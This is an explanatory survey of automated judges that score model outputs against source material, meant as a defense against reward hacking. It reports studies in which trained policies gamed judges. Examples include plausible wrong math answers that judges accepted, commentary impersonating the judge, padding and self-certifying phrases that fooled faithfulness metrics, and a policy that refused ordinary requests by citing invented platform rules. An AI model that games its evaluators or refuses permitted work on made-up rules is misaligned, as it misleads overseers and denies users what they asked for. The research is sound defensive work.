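# Judges that check outputs against source material, as a defense against reward hacking

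## Judges, reward hacking and what a judge can be shown

Language models produce far more text than people can grade, so developers leave much of the grading to software. A judge is any automated scorer of outputs, whether a language model with a grading prompt, a reward model that predicts human preferences, or a learned metric of the kind translation researchers use. The policy is the model whose outputs the judge scores. When developers train or select a policy on a judge's scores, the scores usually go up, but sometimes nothing else improves, which researchers call reward hacking. One proposed defense is to give the judge the source material and have it check the output against that material. Source material is whatever the task supplies for producing or checking the output, such as a document, a source sentence, an image, a specification, or test cases.

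Seeing the source article can change a judge's assessment of a summary. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) includes a machine-written summary of a news article about a volcano in Indonesia. According to the summary, Saturday's eruption killed at least 11 people and injured at least 20 others. Neither figure comes from the article, which mentions that more than a dozen people died when the same volcano erupted in 2014 and that rescue teams were still looking for victims of the new eruption.

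A judge might see only that summary. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) includes a typical prompt for such a judge, which gives it one summary and asks it to rate the grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure from 1 to 5. The volcano summary deserves a 5. Asking more broadly whether the summary is good would hardly help, because casualty figures are expected in a sentence like this, and Zhao and colleagues note that readers may miss an invented quantity unless it is wildly off. A judge that also has the article can look for the eleven deaths, find only the toll from 2014, and mark the claim as unsupported.

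Real scores can diverge in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, give an example of a summary with the false claim that the footballer Harry Kane "features in a new animation", apparently because the article had called him an animated young man. On a scale from 0 to 1, their evaluator gave the summary 0.92 for fluency and 0.41 for consistency with the article. Human experts gave it 1.00 and 0.25. The summarization systems in that paper are old, but Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, still found invented content in summaries by GPT-5.

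A judge can catch one bad summary much more easily than it can stay reliable while a policy trains against it. The argument that source material also helps during such training rests on five premises, and the volcano case supports only the claim that the material makes some errors visible.

### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximize the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution of outputs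 has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

Preference optimization uses the judge's verdicts to pair preferred outputs with rejected ones, then trains the policy to favor the preferred outputs. Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy writes N outputs and the judge picks the one it rates highest, which makes this an easy way to put optimization pressure on a judge. That pressure is limited for any fixed N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper bound on the KL divergence, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16.

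Even a small divergence can expose a judge's mistakes. Suppose 1% of outputs have a feature that the judge overrates so much that it scores them above all others. A batch of 100 independent samples contains at least one such output about 63% of the time, and whenever it does, the judge selects one. This requires no understanding of the judge and no intent to fool it. Training against the same judge makes the feature common in the policy's outputs even without selection.

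*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

In this model, hacking is optimization that accumulates on the bias term. Wahi points out that if the judge adds the same constant to every score, the ranking is still correct, and best-of-N selection picks the same outputs it would have picked under the true reward. Hacking becomes possible when errors differ between outputs the policy can reach, because an overrated output then wins comparisons it should lose. Those errors may be far from the policy's usual behavior or close to it, so a tight limit on drift doesn't guarantee safety.

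### Reward hacking and the hidden check

No one can observe the true reward directly, so researchers measure hacking with a stand-in. One option is a hidden check, a trusted measure of correctness that neither the judge nor the policy sees and that is used only to audit the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls it a "hidden anchor". For math questions, it is an exact match between the final answer and an independent set of solutions. In coding, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) rewards the policy with one set of tests and keeps a separate gold suite for the audit. Where no exact check exists, researchers may fall back on a second model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) evaluates its trained policies with a gold-standard judge. This is a weaker check because two models can miss the same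 errors. Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures and not to treat it as an oracle.

The quantity to watch is the gap between the judge's score and the hidden check's. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and the hidden check passes 60 of the answers. The judge accepts 70: all 60 correct answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The gap is 10 points, and the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 25%. After training, accuracy is still 60%, but the judge accepts 90 answers, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones. The gap is now 30 points and the false-positive rate is 75%.

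The judge in this example was too generous before training began, so only the 20-point increase counts as evidence of hacking. Wahi therefore suggests reporting the gap relative to the starting policy, along with both raw scores. The two scores also need to be on the same scale, because subtracting a percentage of correct answers from a 1-to-5 fluency rating gives a meaningless number.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the real objective must get worse. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for optimization that raises the judge's score while degrading the real objective. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also counts cases where the true reward stays flat. This broader definition is more practical because it covers any rise in the judge's score without the improvement that the score's designers wanted it to track. *Proxy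 Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* classifies single outputs, counting one as a hack when its training score is above one threshold and its gold score is below another. This catches hacks that an average would hide when the policy is improving elsewhere. It also includes ordinary mistakes that the judge missed, so a comparison with the policy before training is still necessary.

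### What the judge may see

Here q stands for the request, x for the source material, a for a reference answer and y for the output. Judges fall into four main arrangements.

| The judge sees | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | r(y) | A fluency prompt that contains a summary and nothing else |
| The request and the output | r(q, y) | A reward model that scores a chatbot's reply to a question |
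| The source material as well | r(q, x, y) | A metric that compares an English translation with the Czech sentence |
| A reference answer as well | r(q, x, a, y) | The same metric with a human translation added |

The same metric can fit both of the last two rows. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained a single translation metric to work from the source sentence alone or from the source plus a reference translation. Their sample input also shows why the request matters. The translation has "draft" where the reference has "draught", which is an error only because the input names the target language as English (United Kingdom).

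A source-conditioned judge receives the source material x, with instructions to check the output y against it. The judge must work out for itself what a correct output would be, whereas a reference answer, a known correct or human-written output, gives it one. For example, an article does not include its best summary, and a Czech sentence does not include its English translation. Specifications and test cases are more like reference answers, but they state only what any correct program must do, and many different programs can do it. Reference answers make the judge's work easier but have drawbacks. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) observe in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that references are expensive to collect, that a task may need several because the same content can be worded in many ways, and that poor references give poor evaluations.

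Some tasks have no source material x separate from the request. A math problem, for example, usually contains everything a solver needs. A judge with an answer key takes the form r(q, a, y) and checks the output against the key rather than against source material.

For a judge that checks a summary against its source, Ding and colleagues define the main verdicts by whether the document implies a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The volcano's death toll belongs in the last group, and they call such a sentence fabricated if outside knowledge does not support it either. They keep a separate label for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. For example, one article mentions that Jack Nicklaus won golf's green jacket six times, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The claim is true, but a reader with only the article and no knowledge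 of golf could not confirm it. Whether a judge should accept it depends on the judge's instructions.

Some qualities of an output don't depend on the source. Ito and colleagues point out that comparing an output with its source is a poor way to detect verbosity, incoherence or rudeness, and that designers therefore combine it with other measures. The rows of the table are not ranked from worst judge to best.

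### Two meanings of "reference-free"

Papers often describe judges as "reference-free", which in translation and summarization means that the judge has no human-written output to compare with. The judge can normally still see the source, though the term doesn't guarantee it. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) write a reference-free metric as a function of the input and the output, and a reference-based metric as one that also takes a gold-standard text. Translation researchers also call reference-free evaluation "quality estimation".

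In work on language-model judges, "reference-free" means that the judge has no answer key. Zhou's reference-free judge receives a math question and a proposed answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a reference-free reward model as one that takes the query and the response, and a reference-based model as one that also takes the ground-truth answer. *From Text to Voice* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the judge is given the gold tool call, which is the correct command for an assistant to send to an outside program. None of these definitions requires the judge to have a document or other material to consult.

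A finding that reference-free judges are easy to fool may concern either r(q, y) or r(q, x, y), and only a finding about r(q, x, y) tests a source-conditioned judge. Even in translation and summarization, the term is used loosely, and Ito and colleagues include metrics that use only the output. Because the label can cover the first three rows of the table, the only safe way to interpret such a finding is to look up what the judge's input contained.

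### Exploits with and without the source

An input-independent exploit is a string or style that raises the score whatever the source material is, so a policy that finds one on one task can use it on all of them. One example is self-certification. A policy could end every summary with a sentence stating that all figures match the original article, and a judge that accepts such assurances would reward every summary. Excess length can work in the same way.

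An input-dependent exploit uses the source material itself, and the simplest example is copying. If a judge checks only faithfulness, meaning whether the source backs every claim in the output, then a summary that repeats the article's opening sentences word for word gets full marks, even though it may leave out most of what mattered. Detecting that omission requires measuring coverage, which is how much of what the task required from the source appears in the output. In translation, the output can simply repeat the source sentence and so match its meaning perfectly. Juraska and colleagues added language labels to their metric's input partly to help it recognize when untranslated text is appropriate.

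*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models the judge's bias as a function of the output alone. This can represent a bias toward long outputs or outputs that certify their own correctness, but not a bias toward text copied from a source. For a judge that sees the source, the bias term has to depend on both the source and the output. Showing the judge the source may therefore remove some exploits and open others. With an article, the judge can check an output's claim that all figures match, but the article also gives the policy text to copy.

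### Metrics and reward models

Researchers working on evaluation metrics and on reward models have run into these problems separately. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that both do the same job of scoring the quality of generated text. Metrics tend to measure one narrow property, while reward models tend to cover many tasks at once. Ito and colleagues, writing about metrics, had already described a reward model as basically the same thing as a metric trained on human judgments.

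Researchers in translation and summarization first rewarded models for word overlap and got disfluent text that maximized the score. They then moved to metrics that compare meaning. Reward models came largely out of work on games and robotics, and the papers that brought them to language models made little use of what metrics researchers had learned. In Gehrmann's citation analysis, fewer than 10% of references go from one field to the other. By neglecting the work on metrics, reward model researchers miss useful tools. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, on a hard set of translation comparisons built for testing reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, although it fell well behind on translations into English.

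Despite the overlap, Gehrmann advises against merging the fields because of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Once a metric has served as the reward, it is no longer independent of the policy and cannot serve as the hidden check.

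## Why a judge without the material rewards plausible errors

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the judge saw a math problem and a solution but no answer key. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the problem asked for the total. A small policy correctly worked out the three numbers as 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times as large, accepted the answer because the solution looked correct, even though the problem contained all the information needed to find the mistake.

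Zhou argues that judges without an answer key generally score how plausible an answer looks, and that training against them makes the policy's wrong answers more plausible.

### Self-play on math problems

Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, one model, Qwen3-4B, was both policy and judge, a setup called self-play. It wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model on those verdicts with preference optimization and repeated the loop once. The hidden check covered 1,319 separate test questions.

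Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by switching off the policy's longer reasoning and having it return only a final answer and a short trace. The policy got about four in five questions wrong, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

Self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The policy still made about as many mistakes, but in the most conservative run the judge accepted 91% of them, up from 65%. The accepted mistakes were neatly laid out with wrong arithmetic, without padding or decoration, and were shorter on average than those that had passed before training. Zhou's control used the same data and training method but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from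 using the judge's scores as the reward.

Self-play widened the gap from 0.51 to 0.74, so only the increase of 0.23 can be attributed to hacking. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, self-play produced clear inflation in three of five runs and none in the other two.

### How large the gap can get

Let EM, for exact match, be the policy's accuracy. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes the correct answers that it doesn't reject, plus the wrong answers that it accepts:

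pass rate = EM·(1 − FNR) + (1 − EM)·FPR

Subtracting EM gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

gap = (1 − EM)·FPR − EM·FNR

Before self-play, EM was 0.209, FPR was 0.651 and FNR was about 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507, and nearly all of it came from wrong answers that the judge accepted. The gap can't exceed 1 − EM, the share of answers that are wrong, because FPR can't exceed 1 and the second term can only subtract. For the starting policy, that limit was 0.791. Self-play raised the gap to 0.735.

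When the policy was usually right, the gap stayed small because the ceiling was low. With step-by-step reasoning switched back on, the policy answered 84% of questions correctly on a variant of the benchmark. The ceiling there was 0.164, and the gap after self-play was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 89% and the judge's pass rate ended up slightly below that. But a small gap doesn't mean the judge is good. In the step-by-step case, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because the policy gave few wrong answers.

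Accuracy can also fall during training, which raises the ceiling. Wang used separate, fixed judges to train policies that wrote out full solutions. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. In the worst pairing, a judge with 1 billion parameters came to accept practically everything while the policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 2%, raising the ceiling from 0.67 to 0.98.

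A policy that starts out fairly accurate can also become less accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style math against a weaker Gemini judge with no answer key. Accuracy peaked at 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training.

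### Other judges accept many of the same mistakes

Self-play might only have taught the policy the quirks of one judge. To check, Zhou gave the 4B policy's answers to judges not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers from the same conservative run that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 0.651 | 0.906 |
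| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 0.438 | 0.552 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play, and requiring three judges to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. The three-judge ensemble accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers over all three runs. Training the policy against the ensemble raised the ensemble's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the ensemble from 56% to 85%.

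Zhou offers a proof that voting can't solve this. If each judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as it looks more plausible, so does any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. Making wrong answers more plausible can't lower their chance of passing under such a rule, and will usually raise it. The proof assumes that one plausibility signal drives all the judges, which the data only partly support. If the three judges had erred independently, about 497 wrong answers would have passed unanimously. The actual number was 581, so their errors are moderately correlated.

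Wang found less transfer between judges. Wrong answers that fooled a 1.5B Qwen judge after training only partly fooled larger Qwen judges and hardly fooled a Llama judge. The choice of judge also mattered more. Late in training, the 7B Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. What the policy tends to write matters as well. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often it produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted that flaw.

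The same pattern appeared in code without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then judge them. Hidden unit tests measured whether the programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 0.20 above the true pass rate. When the judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. An 8B judge choosing from the same programs still had a gap of 0.378.

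The judge's instructions could even change the direction of the error. On those same programs, a Llama judge underestimated the true pass rate by 0.106 with a strict prompt and overestimated it by 0.722 with a lenient one.

### Committing to an answer first

When told to solve each problem itself before scoring the answer, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. A Llama judge's rate fell to 3.5% under the same rule.

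A stricter version hides the policy's answer until the judge has finished. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used its verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's math accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Zhou's explanation is anchoring, meaning that an answer already in view pulls the judge toward agreeing with it. This can be tested with a second ceiling. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, which is no more likely than its making any mistake at all:

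FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

The judge's accuracy has to be measured on the problems the policy gets wrong, which may be harder than average. Zhou puts it at 0.93, so a judge that solved each problem independently and then compared answers would accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The judge that was only told to solve the problem accepted 71.9%, about ten times that ceiling, so it can't have been working this way. The judge that committed to its own answer first was well below the ceiling because two solvers who are both wrong often reach different answers.

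Anchoring may be only part of the explanation. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its output format put the score before the explanation, so it may have chosen a score before doing any working. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems blind had 2,048 tokens to reason, and some of the improvement could come from that extra work.

The remedy also requires a judge that can do the task. On the code problems, committing first cut the 8B judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227, but it raised the 1.7B judge's gap from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of that judge's own programs were wrong. *No Free Labels* (2025) likewise reports that judges struggle with questions they can't answer themselves. And the bound requires answers that can be compared by exact match, which works for a numerical total but not for summaries, since two good summaries of an article will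 rarely have the same wording.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy on stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of short Python programs, and a search kept the ones that scored best on a mix of visible tests and a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured correctness. One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 scored highly but failed the hidden tests, typically because they also merged ranges with a gap between them. In one winning program, the judge described what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for full marks.

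When Opus 4.8 had to commit to its own solution first, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs. That result may be partly luck, since the judge solved the same task only once in three separate attempts. On a second task, parsing durations, its committed solution was wrong, and the number of high-scoring failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the programs ended with exactly the same hidden-test score as the judge's faulty solution.

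Model size was a poor predictor of a judge's reliability. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range-merging task in all three attempts and, as an ordinary judge, accepted only 4 bad programs out of 96. Gozel also checked 24 default judge configurations in widely used evaluation software. None made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer, and nine told it to work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible.

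None of these remedies gave the judge new source material. The math problems and programming tasks already contained all the information the judges needed, but the judges did better when they had to work out an answer before agreeing with one. Part of the problem is therefore that judges anchor on the candidate answer, and a judge that receives a document could still anchor on the summary it is checking.

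Adding a critic is another remedy that needs no extra material. Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to also act as the critic, arguing against its own solutions, and the same weak judge decided which side was right. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win by writing at length.

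### Reasoning judges and invented rules

Many requests have no single right answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests whether a judge that reasons before scoring is safer for such requests. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others gave a score directly. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

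Judges with and without reasoning both agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of examples, but they had very different effects in training. Policies trained against the judges without reasoning eventually received near-maximum scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges only delayed this, and giving a judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request didn't prevent it. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these scores were misleading.

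One Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, the policy generated a refusal stating that the platform's rules forbade such text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal and a set of made-up rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected roughly 100 examples and found the same strategy throughout.

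The trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the researchers rewrote its prompt to target it, and it also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The gold-standard judge's scores rose because of reward hacking, so the judge failed as a hidden check.

The reasoning judges behind these scores were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the policies trained against them scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. Perhaps the small judges had learned the large model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy trained to fool one could also fool the other.

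### The argument for source material

The argument for giving judges source material rests on five premises, and evidence could overturn any of them.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Without the material, a judge can only score how right an output looks. | Judges without it reliably reject plausible errors, even during training. |
| 2. The material settles much of what is right. | Most errors that matter are ones the material can neither reveal nor rule out. |
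| 3. The judge uses the material. | Verdicts stay the same when researchers swap in different material, or input-independent exploits keep working. |
| 4. An output that passes the check does the task. | Outputs pass the check but leave out or get wrong what the user needed. |
| 5. The policy cannot alter, choose or imitate the material. | The policy passes by editing the tests, picking favorable documents or inventing a source. |

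If premise 1 is false, the judge may not need the material. If any of the other four is false, the policy may be able to raise its score without doing the task better.

Premise 1 is too strong for math. When Zhou's judge committed first, it had no source material but still rejected nearly every plausible error, because it could work out the answer. A judge of the volcano summary can't work out what the article said about casualties by reasoning about the summary. The premise is most convincing when the right answer depends on facts that are neither in the request nor known to the judge.

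Most of the evidence here for premise 2 comes from studies that gave judges reference answers rather than source documents. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that giving judges the correct solution fixed 85% of the cases where they had given a wrong answer too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, generally in line with human judgments.

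How much source material helps a judge depends on the task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, says that an answer key makes competition math trivial to check and that good test cases do much the same for code, while fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are easier to check than to solve. Zhou uses nearly the same phrase to mean that checking an answer is harder than recognizing a plausible one. A judge with a source document may still have to do much of that harder work, because it has to find the relevant passage and decide what it implies.

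The physics study also provides evidence on premise 3. When the researchers supplied a false solution, all five judge models marked a correct answer wrong because it didn't match that solution, so they were clearly using the material, though it misled them. Other judges use it less reliably. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with incorrect ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge model had learned in training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge had the true answer to every GSM8K question, but without extra constraints on training, the policy still raised its score by adding brackets and HTML tags.

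Gozel's range-merging programs are a counterexample to premise 4. Every one of them was wrong but passed all the visible tests, which were correct, because none of those tests contained two ranges with the kind of gap that exposed the mistake.

The made-up platform rules show how premise 5 could fail. The policy wrote text that looked like source material, and the judges treated it as genuine. Giving a judge the real rules might let it spot the invented ones, but only if it can tell which text came from the developers and which from the policy. That is harder to guarantee when the policy finds its own documents or can edit the files that contain its tests.

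## Faithfulness metrics for summaries and how they are gamed

News summaries are a convenient test of the argument for giving judges the source material, because the article contains everything the summary should say. Summarization researchers have built many judges that compare the two, usually called factual consistency or factuality metrics. These names are slightly misleading, because the metrics measure faithfulness to the article rather than truth.

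### From sentence pairs to a score

Many faithfulness metrics use textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. An entailment model returns three probabilities: that the first text implies the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. The simplest way to check a summary is to enter the whole article as the first text and the whole summary as the second. This can fail. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), nothing in the article supports the last of the summary's three sentences, but an entailment model gave a probability of 0.91 that the article implied the whole summary. The paper attributes the failure to a difference in length, since such models learn mostly from single sentences rather than whole articles.

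SummaC therefore compares one article sentence with one summary sentence at a time. The table shows this for a three-sentence version of the volcano article and a summary with two claims, using illustrative probabilities.

| Article sentence | Claim: the volcano erupted on Saturday | Claim: the eruption killed at least 11 people |
|---|---|---|
| The volcano erupted again on Saturday. | 0.97 | 0.04 |
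| Rescue teams are looking for victims. | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| More than a dozen people died in the 2014 eruption. | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| **Highest score** | 0.97 | 0.31 |

SummaC keeps the highest number in each column, which is the best support that any article sentence gives the claim, and then averages those numbers. The result is (0.97 + 0.31) / 2 = 0.64. If the pass mark is 0.5, the summary passes even though its death toll is invented. Taking the minimum instead of the average would give 0.31, and the summary would fail.

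Other judges check each claim separately against the whole article. Such a judge might score the eruption claim at 0.98 and the death toll claim at 0.08, accepting the first and rejecting the second. If an accepted claim counts as 1 and a rejected claim as 0, the average is 0.5, the share of claims that the article supports. Taking the minimum instead fails the summary if even one claim is rejected.

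The choice between the average and the minimum matters more once a policy is optimized to raise the score. Suppose the policy adds a third sentence about the rescue teams, copied from the article, which scores 0.99. The average rises from 0.64 to 0.76 even though the false claim is still there, while the minimum stays at 0.31. But using the minimum encourages short summaries. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true sentences, independently, a summary with one true sentence fails 5% of the time and a summary with ten fails 40% of the time.

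Laban and colleagues compared averaging with taking the minimum on six datasets of human-labeled summaries. Averaging reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum reached 68.8%, where guessing would get 50%. Averaging was the better rule for judging a fixed set of summaries, even though it is easier to exploit by padding. A variant called SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%. It learns to use all the scores in a column instead of only the highest, which may be a fluke.

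### Trained checkers, questions and prompts

Comparing single sentences from the summary and the source works poorly when the evidence for a claim is spread over several sentences. AlignScore, a trained checker from 2023, instead splits the source into passages of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words). It scores each summary sentence against every passage, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. Its training set had 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering.

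Small changes can still mislead AlignScore. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a correct claim about Napoleon's wife, and AlignScore's rating only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. When they removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct claim about the height of a mountain range, the rating fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They then trained a similar model on about a tenth of the data, after cleaning it and adding examples with altered names and numbers. This model rated the claim with the misspelled name 0.44 and the claim without the comma 0.86.

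The checker in *MiniCheck* (2024) is designed for sentences that contain several facts. To make training data, the researchers had one language model split a claim into its smallest facts. GPT-4 then wrote two sentences for each fact, neither of which supported it alone, and a document that included all of these sentences. It also wrote versions of the document that left out one of the sentences and usually no longer supported the claim. A model trained on these pairs of documents and claims has to check every fact and combine evidence from different places.

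MiniCheck scores each summary sentence against the document and accepts the sentence if its score is above 0.5. Its 770-million-parameter version was about as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost, which matters if a judge has to score every output during training. These metrics are still in use; *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), for example, applies SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck side by side to machine-written biomedical abstracts.

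*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) uses questions instead of entailment. One model picks names and nouns from the summary and writes a question about each, and another answers them from the article. The faithfulness score is the average overlap between the article's answers and the summary's. For the volcano summary, one question would be how many people Saturday's eruption killed. The summary's answer is "at least 11", and the article has no matching answer, so the overlap for that question is zero.

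QuestEval also measures coverage by working in the other direction, generating questions from the article and checking whether the summary contains the answers. It gives more weight to questions that a human-written summary would probably answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of the scores for the two directions, so it is low if either one is low.

The easiest judge to set up is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a summary's consistency with the article, given both texts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) compared one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, with QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval. UniEval is the evaluator that gave the Harry Kane summary 0.41 for consistency.

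### Corrections, rewording and padding

Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features that can be measured without understanding either text, such as word overlap, shared names and the summary's length relative to the article. When the classifier was confident in its label, they counted the summary as easy if the label was correct and hard if it was wrong.

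All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini fell less. This suggests the metrics partly rely on the same surface features as the classifier. But some of the drop may come from how the summaries were grouped, since a summary with a mistaken human label is also likely to end up in the hard group.

Another test used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. A good metric should score the corrected version higher, and its score should barely change when a language model rewords the original without changing its meaning. Only GPT-4o-mini did both consistently. QuestEval did not score the corrected summaries meaningfully higher. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewordings that added a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". A few of the rewordings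 may have introduced real errors, although Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

Such results vary with the material. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that MiniCheck's scores hardly changed after edits that preserved meaning, while AlignScore's fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased or negated summaries of legal texts.

Padding a summary can raise its score. Ramprasad and Wallace had a language model add an irrelevant sentence from the source to each faulty summary, leaving the error in place. Every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini gave the padded summaries disproportionately high scores, and the increase was often at least as large as the increase from correcting the error. This exploit is input-dependent, like the sentence about rescue teams in the worked example.

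### Phrases that work on any article

Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for exploits that would work regardless of the source document. They took the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric and searched for word pairs that were unusually common in them. Two of these pairs, "the document" and "document discusses", combined to form the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence certifying that the summary entailed the information in the document, with slightly different wording for each metric. They scored the phrase and the sentence alone and at the end of real summaries.

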